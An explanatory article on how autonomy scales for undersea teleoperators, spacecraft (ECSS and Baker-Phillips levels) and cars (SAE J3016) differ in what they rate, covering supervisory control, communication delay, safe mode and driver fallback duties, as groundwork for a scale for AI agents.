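# Why autonomy scales differ between spacecraft, cars, ships and weapons, and what a scale for AI agents must capture

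## What an autonomy scale measures, and the scale the others descend from

An autonomy scale is a set of named levels, degrees or classes that describes how independently a machine acts. Engineers, regulators and armed forces have written scales for spacecraft, cars, ships and military vehicles. Researchers have begun to propose them for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or an email account. The scales are usually short numbered lists, but they grade different things, so "level 4" in one industry has no equivalent in another. Scales for spacecraft grade what a craft can do without contact from the ground. Scales for cars are mainly concerned with who must take over when the system fails. The first scale for ships graded where the crew is, and defence policy is mainly concerned with which decisions about force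 need human judgement.

Most of these lists descend from a table that two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew up in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea arms. Understanding that table, or any list derived from it, requires two distinctions that everyday speech tends to blur.

### Automation, autonomy and rank

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is narrower. It means that a machine determines its own actions, without human intervention, under stated conditions. A dishwasher automates the washing-up, but few people would call it autonomous.

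In practice, people often call a machine autonomous just because no one is operating it. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers on how people and robots interact. In 238 of them, "autonomous" was only a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a meaning, and 178 papers used the word at least partly to mean that a robot ran without an operator's involvement. Taken literally, that standard includes machines that seem odd to call autonomous. Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, sort machines into four levels by how much user input they need, and they concede that an alarm clock technically belongs in the top two levels.

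*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is how far a machine can operate without outside help, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. A machine can have all of one and none of the other. For example, it may do every part of a job unaided, but only when a person orders each part. Whether such a machine counts as highly autonomous depends on which sense a scale uses, and this is seldom stated.

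The other distinction is between lists that only sort and lists that rank. Redfield (2021), in *A review of robotics taxonomies in terms of form and structure*, gives the Library of Congress catalogue as an example of a classification in which each book follows a single path through branching categories. A book on geology is no higher or lower than a book on law. On a ranked, or ordinal, scale, every level has more of the same property than the level below it. The ranks don't show how far apart the levels are, so it makes no sense to average them or to treat level 4 as twice level 2.

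A single level on an autonomy scale can cover very different machines. Kugele and colleagues define "intermittent" autonomy to include any machine that continues to need a person from time to time. This covers both a machine that needs input every other minute and one that needs it once in a million minutes, or roughly every 1.9 years. To separate the two, Kugele and colleagues add a ratio, α, which is the number of time steps without user input divided by the total number of time steps. The first machine scores 0.5 and the second 0.999999.

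Readers also tend to see numbered levels as a ranking, whether or not the scale's designers intended one. Brad Templeton, in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, recounts that SAE International, the engineering society that publishes the road levels, added a statement to the second version of its standard that the numbering was not an ordering. Templeton had urged the change but thought it did not go far enough.

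### Ten levels, from the sea floor

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) covers, in 188 pages, how people control underwater vehicles, arms and sensors from a distance. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Thomas Sheridan's work at MIT, according to a report by the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a United States Navy laboratory that was developing an arm for a free-swimming submersible.

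Divers were by then reaching the limits of depth and skill, or passing them at serious risk. Crewed submersibles needed a pressure vessel and life support, which made them much more expensive than uncrewed ones. The alternative was the teleoperator, a machine with its own sensors and motors that a person controls from elsewhere. It gave a poor view in murky water, its link suffered from delay and noise, and its arms were slower and less dexterous than human hands. Fixed automation was unsuitable because many undersea jobs are different each time. Sheridan and Verplank judged that nobody yet had fully independent robots or understood how to build them.

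So they looked at the middle ground between manual and automatic control, where a person hands part of a job to a computer, watches, and steps in when necessary. They called this supervisory control. In a system that T. L. Brooks was developing in the same laboratory, for example, the operator taught an arm to unscrew a nut by storing a string of commands: grip the nut, give it half a turn, pull. If the arm then sensed more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm went back for another turn. If it sensed less, the nut was free and the program ended. After that, the operator could run the whole job with one button, and could still take over by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

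The 1978 table set out ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Johnson and colleagues describe the original as three pages long and concerned with decision making "for a single elemental decisive step". One column listed what the person does, another listed what the computer does, and arrows showed which act depended on which. The six kinds of act were requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person about it.

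Few later authors reproduce all this. What most people know is a condensed list of ten lines, in the form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it. The list describes only the computer's side. Putting the person back gives roughly this:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
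| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes the suggestion or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts automatically after a limited time for a veto | Vetoes in time, or lets the action run |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns what happened |
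| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | May never hear |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Has no part |

As the right-hand column shows, the scale uses one rising number for three different things: how much choice the person has, whether the computer needs their consent, and whether they are told what it did. From level 2 to level 4 the person still decides, and the levels differ only in how many options the computer leaves open. If the person doesn't respond, nothing happens at level 5, but at level 6 the action goes ahead. From level 7 to level 9 the computer has already acted, and the levels differ only in whether the person is told.

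Johnson and colleagues doubt, for a related reason, that the ten steps are ranked, since gathering options may not be a lesser job than choosing among them. At level 3 the person makes the choice, but the computer may hold most of the power if it filters the options and the person has no other way to find out what they were.

The condensed list also lost some useful detail. At level 6 in the original, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it"; in the short list, the person gets only a "restricted time to veto". The short list also omitted the original title's limit to a single step. Level 10 originally meant that a computer had complete independence in one decision, but later researchers applied it to whole activities by teams of people and machines. The table also assumed a supervisor, since only the person could request options and only the computer could report to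 the person.

Sheridan seems to have been uneasy about how the list was used, remarking in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) reports that by 2018 Sheridan was insisting that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation". Ben Shneiderman goes further in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), calling the one-dimensional list "mind-limiting".

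### One number or four

Parasuraman and colleagues kept the levels but assigned one to each of four stages of a task, rather than one to the whole task. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting, and each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. They wanted to give designers a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, since in their view automation changes what people do instead of merely replacing them. The 2026 code for autonomous ships uses the same four stages.

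A year earlier, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had already given a reason to look at the parts of a task separately. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, they had people run a control task with different parts of it automated. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. This result does not fit a single ladder well, because a shared job sits between a manual one and an automatic one and should presumably give middling results. When the computer selected the option, operators had less work and a better grasp of the situation, but performance improved only slightly.

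Three ways of heating a building show what the four stages add. A plain wall thermostat switches the boiler on when the room falls below a target temperature. A "smart" thermostat plans the heating and sends each plan to the resident's phone for approval. In an old office block, a caretaker walks round with a thermometer and types the readings into a planning program, which proposes a boiler setting for the caretaker to approve.

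| | Wall thermostat | Smart thermostat | Caretaker and program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Machine, from one sensor | Machine, from many sensors and a weather forecast | Person |
| Analysing it | Machine, by comparing two numbers | Machine, by predicting how fast the house will cool | Machine, by predicting how fast the block will cool |
| Deciding | Machine | Machine proposes, person approves | Machine proposes, person approves |
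| Acting | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Level on the ten-level list | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The crudest device gets the highest score, 8, because it switches the boiler on and off without approval and shows what it is doing only to someone who looks. Adding a lamp that lights in the living room whenever the boiler fires would arguably lower the score to 7 without changing the heating.

The two systems at level 5 are the more instructive pair. Suppose a sensor in each building sits too close to a radiator and reads too warm all winter. The resident with the phone sees only the system's readings, finds the plan reasonable and approves it. The caretaker of the office block has just walked down the cold corridor and would probably refuse. Both systems are rated 5, even though approval is a real check in the office block and close to a formality in the house.

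Even the rating of 8 applies to only one decision, whether to run the boiler now. On a plain thermostat, the resident chose the 20-degree target with no help, so that decision is at level 1.

Four settings are harder to rank than one, because one can rise without the others. Redfield breaks down a later ten-level scale for robots, by Beer and others, according to who senses, who plans and who acts. Three neighbouring levels have the same division of labour, with person and robot both sensing and planning, and the robot acting. Near the top, moving up from "executive control" to "supervisory control" gives the robot all of the planning but brings the person back into the sensing. On the scale, this is a step towards full autonomy, though a designer who cared mostly about what the person can see might count it as a step back.

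### Four questions to put to any scale

Autonomy scales differ between industries mainly in what they rate, which variable rises from level to level, who assigns the level, and what consequences the level has.

An autonomy scale may rate a whole vehicle, one of its features or a single function, meaning one separable job such as steering or keeping a lookout. Sheridan and Verplank rated a single decision, which is smaller still. Kugele and colleagues argue that autonomy belongs to functions and only loosely to whole systems. Their example is a car that drives itself while the passengers choose the radio station. They hold that a car is autonomous if all its functions are and not autonomous if none are, but that nothing precise can be said about the whole car in between. Automation also varies among the systems that a single airline flight depends on. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety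 reference site, contrasts the autopilots and flight management systems long established in cockpits with air traffic controllers' workstations, where decision aids at levels 2 to 5 were only beginning to appear.

Autonomy scales are usually taken to measure how little the person does. Kim and colleagues treat this as independent of how much the machine does, so the machine doesn't necessarily take on whatever the person gives up. A remotely piloted robot and a swarm of drones can both need heavy involvement from an operator, yet the swarm does far more towards the goal by itself. A scale based only on the operator's involvement would put them at the same level.

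A researcher, a regulator or the manufacturer may assign the level. Anyone with a log of user inputs could calculate the ratio α for a machine and check somebody else's figure. But Canellas and Haga point to a clause in the SAE standard for road vehicles under which levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. Two cars that behave identically could in principle have different levels if their makers intended different things.

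An autonomy level can have no legal consequences. Sheridan and Verplank's levels described design options, and moving an underwater arm from level 5 to level 6 added no legal duties. SAE likewise describes its levels as a classification that "imposes no requirements". But the United States road-safety regulator adopted the SAE levels as its standard categories, and Canellas and Haga wrote in 2020 that level 2 was the highest level many states allowed without formal regulation. Manufacturers chose the levels for their own cars, so by then their choice could determine how closely a state scrutinized a car.

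## Spacecraft: how long the machine must manage without contact

Controllers often cannot reach their spacecraft, and this has shaped how space engineers grade autonomy more than any wish to do without people has. Radio signals take time to arrive, antennas on Earth can usually follow a spacecraft for only part of the day, and the Sun sometimes blocks the link.

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel one way between Earth and the Moon. Between Earth and Mars it takes from about 3 minutes, when the planets are closest, to about 22. Better equipment cannot shorten this communication delay, because radio waves already travel at the speed of light.

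A loss of contact is a period with no link at all. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one ground station in roughly ten minutes, so an operator with few stations is out of contact for most of the day. For craft farther from Earth, the longest planned gap comes from solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and the craft and disrupts the signal. For Mars this happens about every 26 months and lasts around two weeks.

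### Why nobody steers a Mars rover by hand

Suppose a Mars rover is driving at 4 centimetres a second, the delay is 20 minutes each way, and the rover's camera photographs a patch of soft sand ahead. The picture takes 20 minutes to reach Earth. If a controller sends a stop command the moment it appears, the command takes another 20 minutes to arrive. By then 2,400 seconds have passed since the picture, and the rover has travelled

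0.04 m/s × 2,400 s = 96 m.

The figure is about 14 metres when Mars is at its closest and about 10 centimetres on the Moon. A patient person on Earth could probably drive the same rover on the Moon.

Four centimetres a second is a realistic rover speed. Ocón, Dragomir and colleagues report in *Autonomous Decision Making* that a test rover on Earth averaged 4.72 centimetres a second over a 486-metre drive. They estimate that rovers on Mars travel around 50 to 150 metres a day. A rover that relied on stop commands could therefore keep driving blindly for about as far as it normally travels in a day.

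One way to handle the delay is to drive a little and wait. In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, at MIT, studied how people work a remote arm through a delay of a few seconds. Operators settled into making a short movement, waiting to see the result, and then making the next. This works, but the total wait is the number of moves multiplied by the signal's round-trip time. A rover that crossed 100 metres in 2-metre steps would need 50 moves. With a 40-minute round trip for each, the waiting alone would take more than 33 hours, longer than a day on Mars. Ferrell and Sheridan's alternative was supervisory control, which Sheridan and Verplank later applied to undersea work.

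Casasco (2026) writes in *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA* that engineers first introduced autonomy on missions where commanding from the ground could take longer than the craft had to react. Landing is the clearest example, because the descent is quick and engineers may know too little about the atmosphere and the surface to plan every move beforehand.

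### Commands, events and goals

The European Space Agency (ESA), national space agencies and industry associations write joint standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Their standard *Space segment operability* (ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, 2025) covers autonomy on uncrewed spacecraft. It defines on-board autonomy as the ability to manage normal operations or emergencies "without ground segment intervention for a given period of time". This wording dates from the standard's first edition (2005). The ground segment is the control centre, its staff and its antennas.

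So the definition includes a length of time, which the MIT list of ten levels did not. The four levels for carrying out a mission, E1 to E4, grade the kind of instruction the craft can work from and don't include a length of time. The right-hand column below shows how each level might apply to photographing a rock.

| Level | What the craft can do | Photographing a rock |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Follow commands from the ground in real time, with a few stored commands for safety | A controller sends "turn", checks the result, then sends "take picture" |
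| E2 | Work through a schedule that the ground has written in advance | The craft turns at 10:00 and takes the picture at 10:05 |
| E3 | React to events by running stored procedures | If the camera is too cold, the craft runs a warm-up procedure first |
| E4 | Work towards goals and replan when necessary | The craft receives "photograph this rock today" and works out the steps |

From E1 to E4, ground controllers leave more undecided when they send instructions. At E2 they have fixed each action and its timing. At E3 they have fixed the response to each event they foresaw, and at E4 they may have fixed only the result. Communication delay rules out some of these levels for some jobs. Controllers can drive a Mars rover at E1, for example, only by the slow method of moving it and then waiting.

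The boundary between E2 and E3 is less clear than the table suggests. In ECSS's 2008 edition, E2 meant storing commands for release at a set time. The 2025 revision calls them "deferred" commands, and the craft may release them at a set time or position. Reaching a position is arguably an event, and reacting to events is supposed to distinguish E3 from E2.

Specialists seem to disagree about whether any mission has reached E4, the top level. Ocón and colleagues at the aerospace company GMV wrote that no space mission had yet used it. But Casasco describes an experiment on Earth Observing-1, an American satellite, in which on-board software detected events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, planned a response and generated the detailed commands. That looks a lot like E4. The GMV engineers may not have counted an experiment, or they may have meant something stricter by working from goals.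 The standard describes each level in only a line or two and includes no test for it, so it can't resolve the disagreement.

Data storage has its own two levels. After a failure or a loss of contact, a D1 craft can store essential operating data, while a D2 craft can store all its data, including scientific measurements. ECSS keeps these levels separate from the E levels because an E4 craft with only D1 storage could replan its own operations and still lose most of its observations, with nowhere to store them until contact resumed.

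### The blanks that each mission fills in

The standard leaves the lengths of time as named blanks, which each mission fills in for itself. Four of them matter most here:

- **Normal operations without contact.** The craft must be able to carry on with its mission for at least this many days. For deep space, ECSS gives a typical value of 10 days plus the longest conjunction. If the longest conjunction lasts 14 days, the craft needs 24.
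- **Survival after a serious failure.** The craft must be able to stay safe for at least this many days after a failure that it cannot fix. The recommended minimum for deep space is again the longest conjunction plus 10 days.
- **Response time for the ground.** Controllers must never have to react in less than this many hours. Critical phases of a mission get a separate figure.
- **Silence.** If no command arrives for this long, the craft must start a recovery, for example by reconfiguring its radio equipment.

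The response time gives supervisors time to react, because designers have to build the craft so that its safety never depends on people acting faster than that. The silence limit protects against a failure of the craft's own receiver, which the ground would have no way to report to it. Controllers can change the limit, and they would presumably need to check it before a conjunction. If it were shorter than the gap in contact, a healthy craft would start trying to repair a working radio.

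A mission's autonomy level and the time it can manage without contact can vary independently. An E2 craft with a month of commands in its schedule may last longer without contact than an E4 craft that needs a new navigation update every week. It is therefore hard to tell from an E4 rating alone whether a craft could get through a conjunction.

The ratio α from Kugele and colleagues, the share of time steps without user input, doesn't show the longest time a spacecraft can work without contact either, because it is an average. A probe that works alone for 24 days and then needs a day of contact scores 24/25, or 0.96. A satellite that works alone for 24 hours and then needs an hour of contact gets the same score, but only the probe would get through a 14-day conjunction.

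Cost and workload, as well as physics, affect how long a spacecraft must manage without contact. ECSS notes that making a craft easier to operate can raise the cost of building it but lowers the cost of running it. In aerobraking, a craft dips repeatedly into a planet's upper atmosphere to slow down and shrink its orbit, and its controllers have to predict each pass and prepare commands for it. Casasco reports that this work remained heavy on ESA's Trace Gas Orbiter at Mars, even with partly autonomous techniques. Studies for EnVision, ESA's planned Venus mission, found that more on-board navigation and control could let the craft manage without contact for 7 to 9 days. The main purpose is to reduce the controllers' workload.

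Ramses, a mission to the asteroid Apophis, has a tighter timetable because it will arrive shortly before the asteroid's closest approach to Earth. Its course corrections will come too often for ground controllers to handle each one. The plan allows one week of checks under ground control after arrival, then requires autonomous navigation.

Near Earth, the risk of collision can also limit how long a craft should go without contact. ESA describes a study with Airbus France of satellites that use electric propulsion, whose slow transfers between orbits involve a lot of repetitive work. However autonomous the satellite was, ground controllers still had to know its position, plans and performance to manage the risk of collision, so they had to monitor it at some minimum frequency. Even a satellite that could fly itself for a month may have less information than ground controllers about the debris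 in its path.

### Faults and safe mode

The 2008 edition also had two levels for handling faults. An F1 craft detected a failure, reported it, isolated the faulty part and put itself into a safe state. An F2 craft did the same and then restored normal operations, including the production of scientific or other data, so that the mission could continue.

The usual fallback is safe mode, a reduced state in which the craft keeps itself running until controllers intervene. The 2025 standard requires the craft to be able to stay in safe mode, with a permanent radio link, for much longer than the ground needs to react. If it can't reach a stable safe mode, for example because a solar flare has blinded its star sensors, it drops into survival mode, where the link may be intermittent or missing. It then keeps trying to return to safe mode by itself, unless controllers have switched that function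 off.

Even an E4 craft, once a fault has put it into safe mode, must not return to normal operations on its own initiative. Someone on Earth has to start the return, which the craft then completes without further help.

The October 2025 revision kept the E and D levels and removed the F table. The main changes to the rules on autonomy are these:

| | 2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault handling | Two levels, F1 and F2 | No levels, but detailed requirements for detection, isolation and recovery |
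| Time without contact | Separate periods for running the mission and storing its data | One period for both |
| The ground's control over autonomous functions | Can override any of them | Can enable and disable each of them |
| Return from the fallback state | From survival mode, under ground control | From safe mode, under ground control |

ECSS doesn't explain in its list of changes why it removed the F levels. A plausible reason is that a real craft can show both F1 and F2 behaviour. It may respond to one failure by switching to a spare sensor and carrying on (F2), and to a worse one by going into safe mode (F1). Both editions require the craft to handle each failure at the lowest possible level of its systems and to pass what it cannot fix to the next level up, with the ground at the top. A single F number for the whole craft would not show which failures it could survive without stopping.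 The 2025 text comes closer to showing this by requiring normal operations to continue through the failures the designers have covered.

The rule on disabling functions gives ground controllers a great deal of control. In normal operation, a function they have switched off must stay off until they switch it on again. But they cannot disable a fuse by radio, and a craft that has started to enter safe mode must normally finish. Controllers may switch off automatic entry into safe mode, but ECSS treats this as a last resort and requires protection against doing it by accident.

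Although the standard protects the ground's authority over a spacecraft, controllers 20 light minutes away can't intervene as quickly as a driver can grab a steering wheel. They will usually learn about an action they dislike too late to stop it. They can, however, decide beforehand which functions may act, and change the settings before the next time.

Safe mode also works only when waiting is harmless. A probe between planets can turn its solar panels to the Sun and wait for weeks, but a lander halfway to the surface cannot. The standard partly accounts for this by defining a separate response time for critical phases. In the last minutes before touchdown, however, no response time is short enough to help, so the craft must be able to handle any survivable fault on its own.

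### Crewed vehicles and one level per function

The ECSS standard applies only to uncrewed craft, which operate without people whenever they operate without the ground. A crewed craft can operate without the ground and still rely on the people aboard. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as achieving goals "while operating independently of external control", and under it a system can include people as well as machines. By that definition, a crew that learns to repair its ship without advice from Earth makes the ship more autonomous, even though its machines do no more work than before.

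Distance is still a reason to give more work to the machines. According to Watson, Johnson and Trevino, in *System Engineering of Autonomous Space Vehicles*, human missions more than 5 light minutes (about 90 million kilometres) from Earth need fully autonomous systems, because a small crew with a limited range of skills cannot manage a large and complex spacecraft alone. Mars is farther away than that most of the time. A control centre on Earth can call in a specialist for each subsystem, but the signal delay makes that expertise useless in an emergency.

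But "fully autonomous" can't be the right target for every job on a crewed spacecraft. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle*, Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003) objected that earlier work assumed every system should aim for complete independence from people. Their team, which was developing the SMART project at NASA's Johnson Space Center, built a tool for choosing a suitable level of autonomy for each function. The scale had eight levels, set separately for observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which are much like the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues.

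Like those stages, the tool was for designers, who would set the levels before anyone built the machine. A low level for a particular function could then be a deliberate choice rather than a sign of backwardness. But the result is a long list of settings, which is hard to compare between vehicles or to explain in a sentence.

NASA's 2018 taxonomy has no levels. It lists 22 technical abilities and activities, from sensing and fault diagnosis to testing, in no order of priority. It also states that autonomy is not the same as artificial intelligence, though autonomy may use AI methods. Casasco makes the same point. For example, a timer that releases stored commands gives a probe some autonomy without using AI.

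### Six levels modelled on cars

*Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) instead proposes a single number for the whole craft, on a scale of six levels from 0 to 5. Daniel Baker, of the defence company BlueHalo, and Sean Phillips, of the United States Air Force Research Laboratory, made the levels parallel to those for cars and aircraft so that they would be familiar to lawmakers, officials and the general public.

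| Level | What the craft does | What the ground does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Basic controllability | Enters safe mode when something goes wrong | Analyses, decides and commands everything else |
| 1: Ground systems assistance | Reports on its own condition and surroundings | Checks the reports and commands the craft |
| 2: Advanced assistance | Forecasts risks and proposes remedies | Starts any action |
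| 3: Partial automation | Carries out its own remedies and proposes mission plans | Approves the mission plans |
| 4: Full automation | Makes and carries out mission plans, then reports | Monitors on a regular schedule |
| 5: Autonomous | Also sets the mission's parameters, and reports on request | Checks occasionally |

The number of levels comes from the scale for cars, but the levels are defined more like those on Sheridan and Verplank's list. They rise as the craft needs less approval and has to send the ground fewer reports. The step from 4 to 5, where reports go from routine to "available on request", is almost the same as the step from 7 to 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's list.

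Copying the form of the car levels also hides an important difference. The ability to reach a safe state without a person's help belongs to the upper levels for cars, but it is at level 0 on this spacecraft scale because nearly every spacecraft must have it.

Baker and Phillips mention communication delays and gaps among the reasons for automating spacecraft, but their levels don't specify a length of time. A level 4 craft might manage alone for an afternoon or a month. The levels also combine several abilities. A craft that repairs most of its own faults but otherwise follows a fixed schedule from the ground would be E2 and F2 under the 2008 European levels, which describes it fairly well. On the six-level scale, it meets half of what level 3 requires, because it acts on faults without approval but cannot propose a mission plan.

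Baker and Phillips acknowledge this sort of weakness. They expect the levels to be useful in "public relations and marketing materials", but they admit that the terms are open to interpretation and that the scale offers little help to designers. The proposal is reasonable for that limited purpose. The risk is that someone will later base a contract or a regulation on a scale meant for marketing.

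### A capable planner on Earth

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a general-purpose AI model to plan drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. The model ran on Earth. It chose points along the route, and the engineers checked the plan before sending the commands.

The rover's rating on the European scale would have been the same if a human, rather than the model, had planned the route. The rover received a route already worked out on Earth, which is E2, with some E3 behaviour where its own navigation steered around obstacles. If engineers had put the same model on the rover and sent it only a destination, the rating would have been E4, even though the model's planning ability would have been unchanged.

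A rover can also reach E4 while achieving few of its goals. Ocón and colleagues describe field tests of a rover that took high-level goals and planned on board how to meet them. The planner averaged 0.23 seconds per plan, against a limit of 10 seconds, but the rover achieved only about 15 per cent of the goals it planned. In the tests where a detector added new goals when it spotted something of scientific interest, the rover handled 111 goals and achieved 10. The rover was a demonstrator, so the low success rate isn't damning, and it still operated at E4, the highest European level. The E levels record where the planning happens, so treating them as a measure of ability would give the wrong idea of both rovers.

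ECSS has a good reason to grade autonomy this way. When Mars is behind the Sun, even the best planner in California cannot help the rover, which must rely on what it has on board.

Describing the whole operation, including the people and software on Earth, requires a separate scale for the ground. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, propose one with six levels that closely follow those for the craft. They suggest that the ground may be the best place to begin adding autonomy, because engineers can test and correct algorithms there faster than on a satellite. The model that planned the Perseverance drives did one of the jobs that define level 3 on this ground scale, which is to develop a plan for people to approve. But level 3 also requires the software to act on its own remedies for faults and risks without approval. The drive planner had no such authority, so strictly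 it belongs at level 2 or below.

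## Cars: who must take over when the system fails

A car on a motorway can't wait for help the way most spacecraft can, but it normally has a licensed driver within reach of the wheel. The road levels therefore had little need to cover distance or delay. They had to define which parts of driving the person in the seat could stop doing, and whether that person had to be ready to resume them.

### From a German legal question to a numbered list

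The road levels began with a project at the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). In *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation* (2012), Tom Gasser and colleagues considered whether drivers using the new systems could still meet their duties under German law. To answer that, they first had to describe what those drivers would be doing.

They settled on five categories: driver only, assisted, partially automated, highly automated and fully automated. In a partially automated car, the driver had to watch the system constantly. In a highly automated one, the driver could look away but had to take over on request, with some time to do so. A fully automated car would also ask the driver to take over, but would bring itself to a safe state if nobody responded.

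The United States road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its own levels in May 2013, numbered 0 to 4. At level 3, the driver could hand over all safety-critical work in some conditions but was expected to remain available for occasional control. At level 4, the vehicle drove itself for an entire trip, with or without anyone aboard. These levels left no obvious place for a feature that drives only on motorways but can stop safely without help. Such a feature goes beyond level 3 because nobody has to be available, but it falls short of level 4 because it doesn't cover the entire trip.

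SAE International published the first edition of its standard, J3016, in January 2014. According to In Compliance's *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report*, it was only an "information report" at that stage, and had a slightly different title. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which includes a short history. The task force largely adopted the BASt categories, changed some names, added definitions and put a sixth level on top. The three lists correspond roughly as follows:

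| BASt, 2012 | NHTSA, 2013 | SAE, since 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 0 | 0: No driving automation |
| Assisted | 1 | 1: Driver assistance |
| Partially automated | 2 | 2: Partial driving automation |
| Highly automated | 3 | 3: Conditional driving automation |
| Fully automated | 3 or 4 | 4: High driving automation |
| None | 4 | 5: Full driving automation |

SAE revised the standard in 2016, 2018 and 2021. It worked on the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in a group that SAE says included representatives from nine countries. No newer edition has appeared, and ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically the same text, is also still current. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project to replace the ISO version that began in August 2023.

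### Four tests, six levels

The SAE levels rate features, not whole vehicles. One car might have adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. The level that applies at any moment depends on which feature the driver has switched on.

The SAE levels also cover only part of what people usually mean by driving. They include split-second tasks such as steering and braking, and tactical ones such as changing lanes or choosing a speed. They leave out decisions about whether, when and where to go, so a taxi fleet whose software also chose the destinations would not be rated at a higher level.

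The level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who performs the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. It also depends on whether operating limits apply, such as certain roads, speeds or weather.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating limits |
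|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | No |

Level 0 can include several automated features. Automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels in a skid, are both at Level 0 because they act only for a moment and don't change the driver's job. Ordinary cruise control is at Level 0 too, because it holds a speed without reacting to traffic. NHTSA had given stability control as an example of its level 1, so it dropped a level when the United States switched scales.

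At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed for a sustained period. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is the usual example. At Level 2 the system controls both, and the driver supervises.

A Level 3 feature might do all the driving in dense, slow traffic on a motorway, then prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over when the traffic clears. At Level 4, nobody has to respond to such a prompt. If a car using a Level 4 motorway feature reaches its exit while the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the car must stop safely on its own.

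Level 5 has no operating limits of this kind. The system must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car. It may pull over in a blizzard and wait, as a sensible driver would. A car can also still be Level 5 if its maker keeps it out of Canada for legal or business reasons.

Unlike the other three tests, which concern the division of labour between person and machine, the fourth concerns the conditions in which the system works. SAE calls these conditions the operational design domain. It acknowledges that they are independent of the division of labour and that it combined the two in one list for simplicity.

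A system at a higher level can be easier to build than one at a lower level. Driverless airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International therefore says an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 must give both its level and its operating limits, but in everyday use people tend to quote just the level.

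### Level 2 or 3: watching, or waiting for an alarm

The system steers and controls the speed at both Level 2 and Level 3. The levels differ in who must watch for hazards, such as a ladder that has fallen off the truck ahead. A Level 2 feature recognises some hazards and may brake for many of them, but the driver must notice and respond to the rest, with or without a warning. A Level 3 feature must handle all of them while it is on and within its operating limits.

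The person in a Level 3 car still has a duty, which SAE calls receptivity. They must respond to a request to take over, much as a person can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it all day. They must also notice obvious mechanical failures. SAE expects the user to feel a burst tyre and act without a request, but not to notice the glass dropping out of a side mirror. After making a request, the car must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds.

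Whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel doesn't determine a system's SAE level. General Motors sells a feature called Super Cruise that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, while a camera checks that they are looking ahead. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, explained in an interview with SAE International that Super Cruise is Level 2 because it doesn't guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong.

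Several suppliers were then advertising "Level 2-Plus", which Wendling rejected: "There are no in-betweens!" A maker can't claim that a car does all the driving while expecting the driver to watch for its mistakes, because a car that needs watching is Level 2, however rare its mistakes are.

### Level 3 or 4: a safe stop every time

Level 3 and Level 4 systems can both do all of the driving, but only a Level 4 system guarantees that the car can reach a stable, stopped state without anyone's help. SAE calls this state a minimal risk condition.

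Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a clear hard shoulder, but may need the person to take over on a bridge without one. Such a car is still Level 3 even if it stops safely in 99 cases out of 100, and SAE doesn't allow its maker to call it a "partial" Level 4 or a 3.9. The two fault levels that ECSS dropped for spacecraft had a similar problem, but SAE kept its levels by classifying each car by its worst case.

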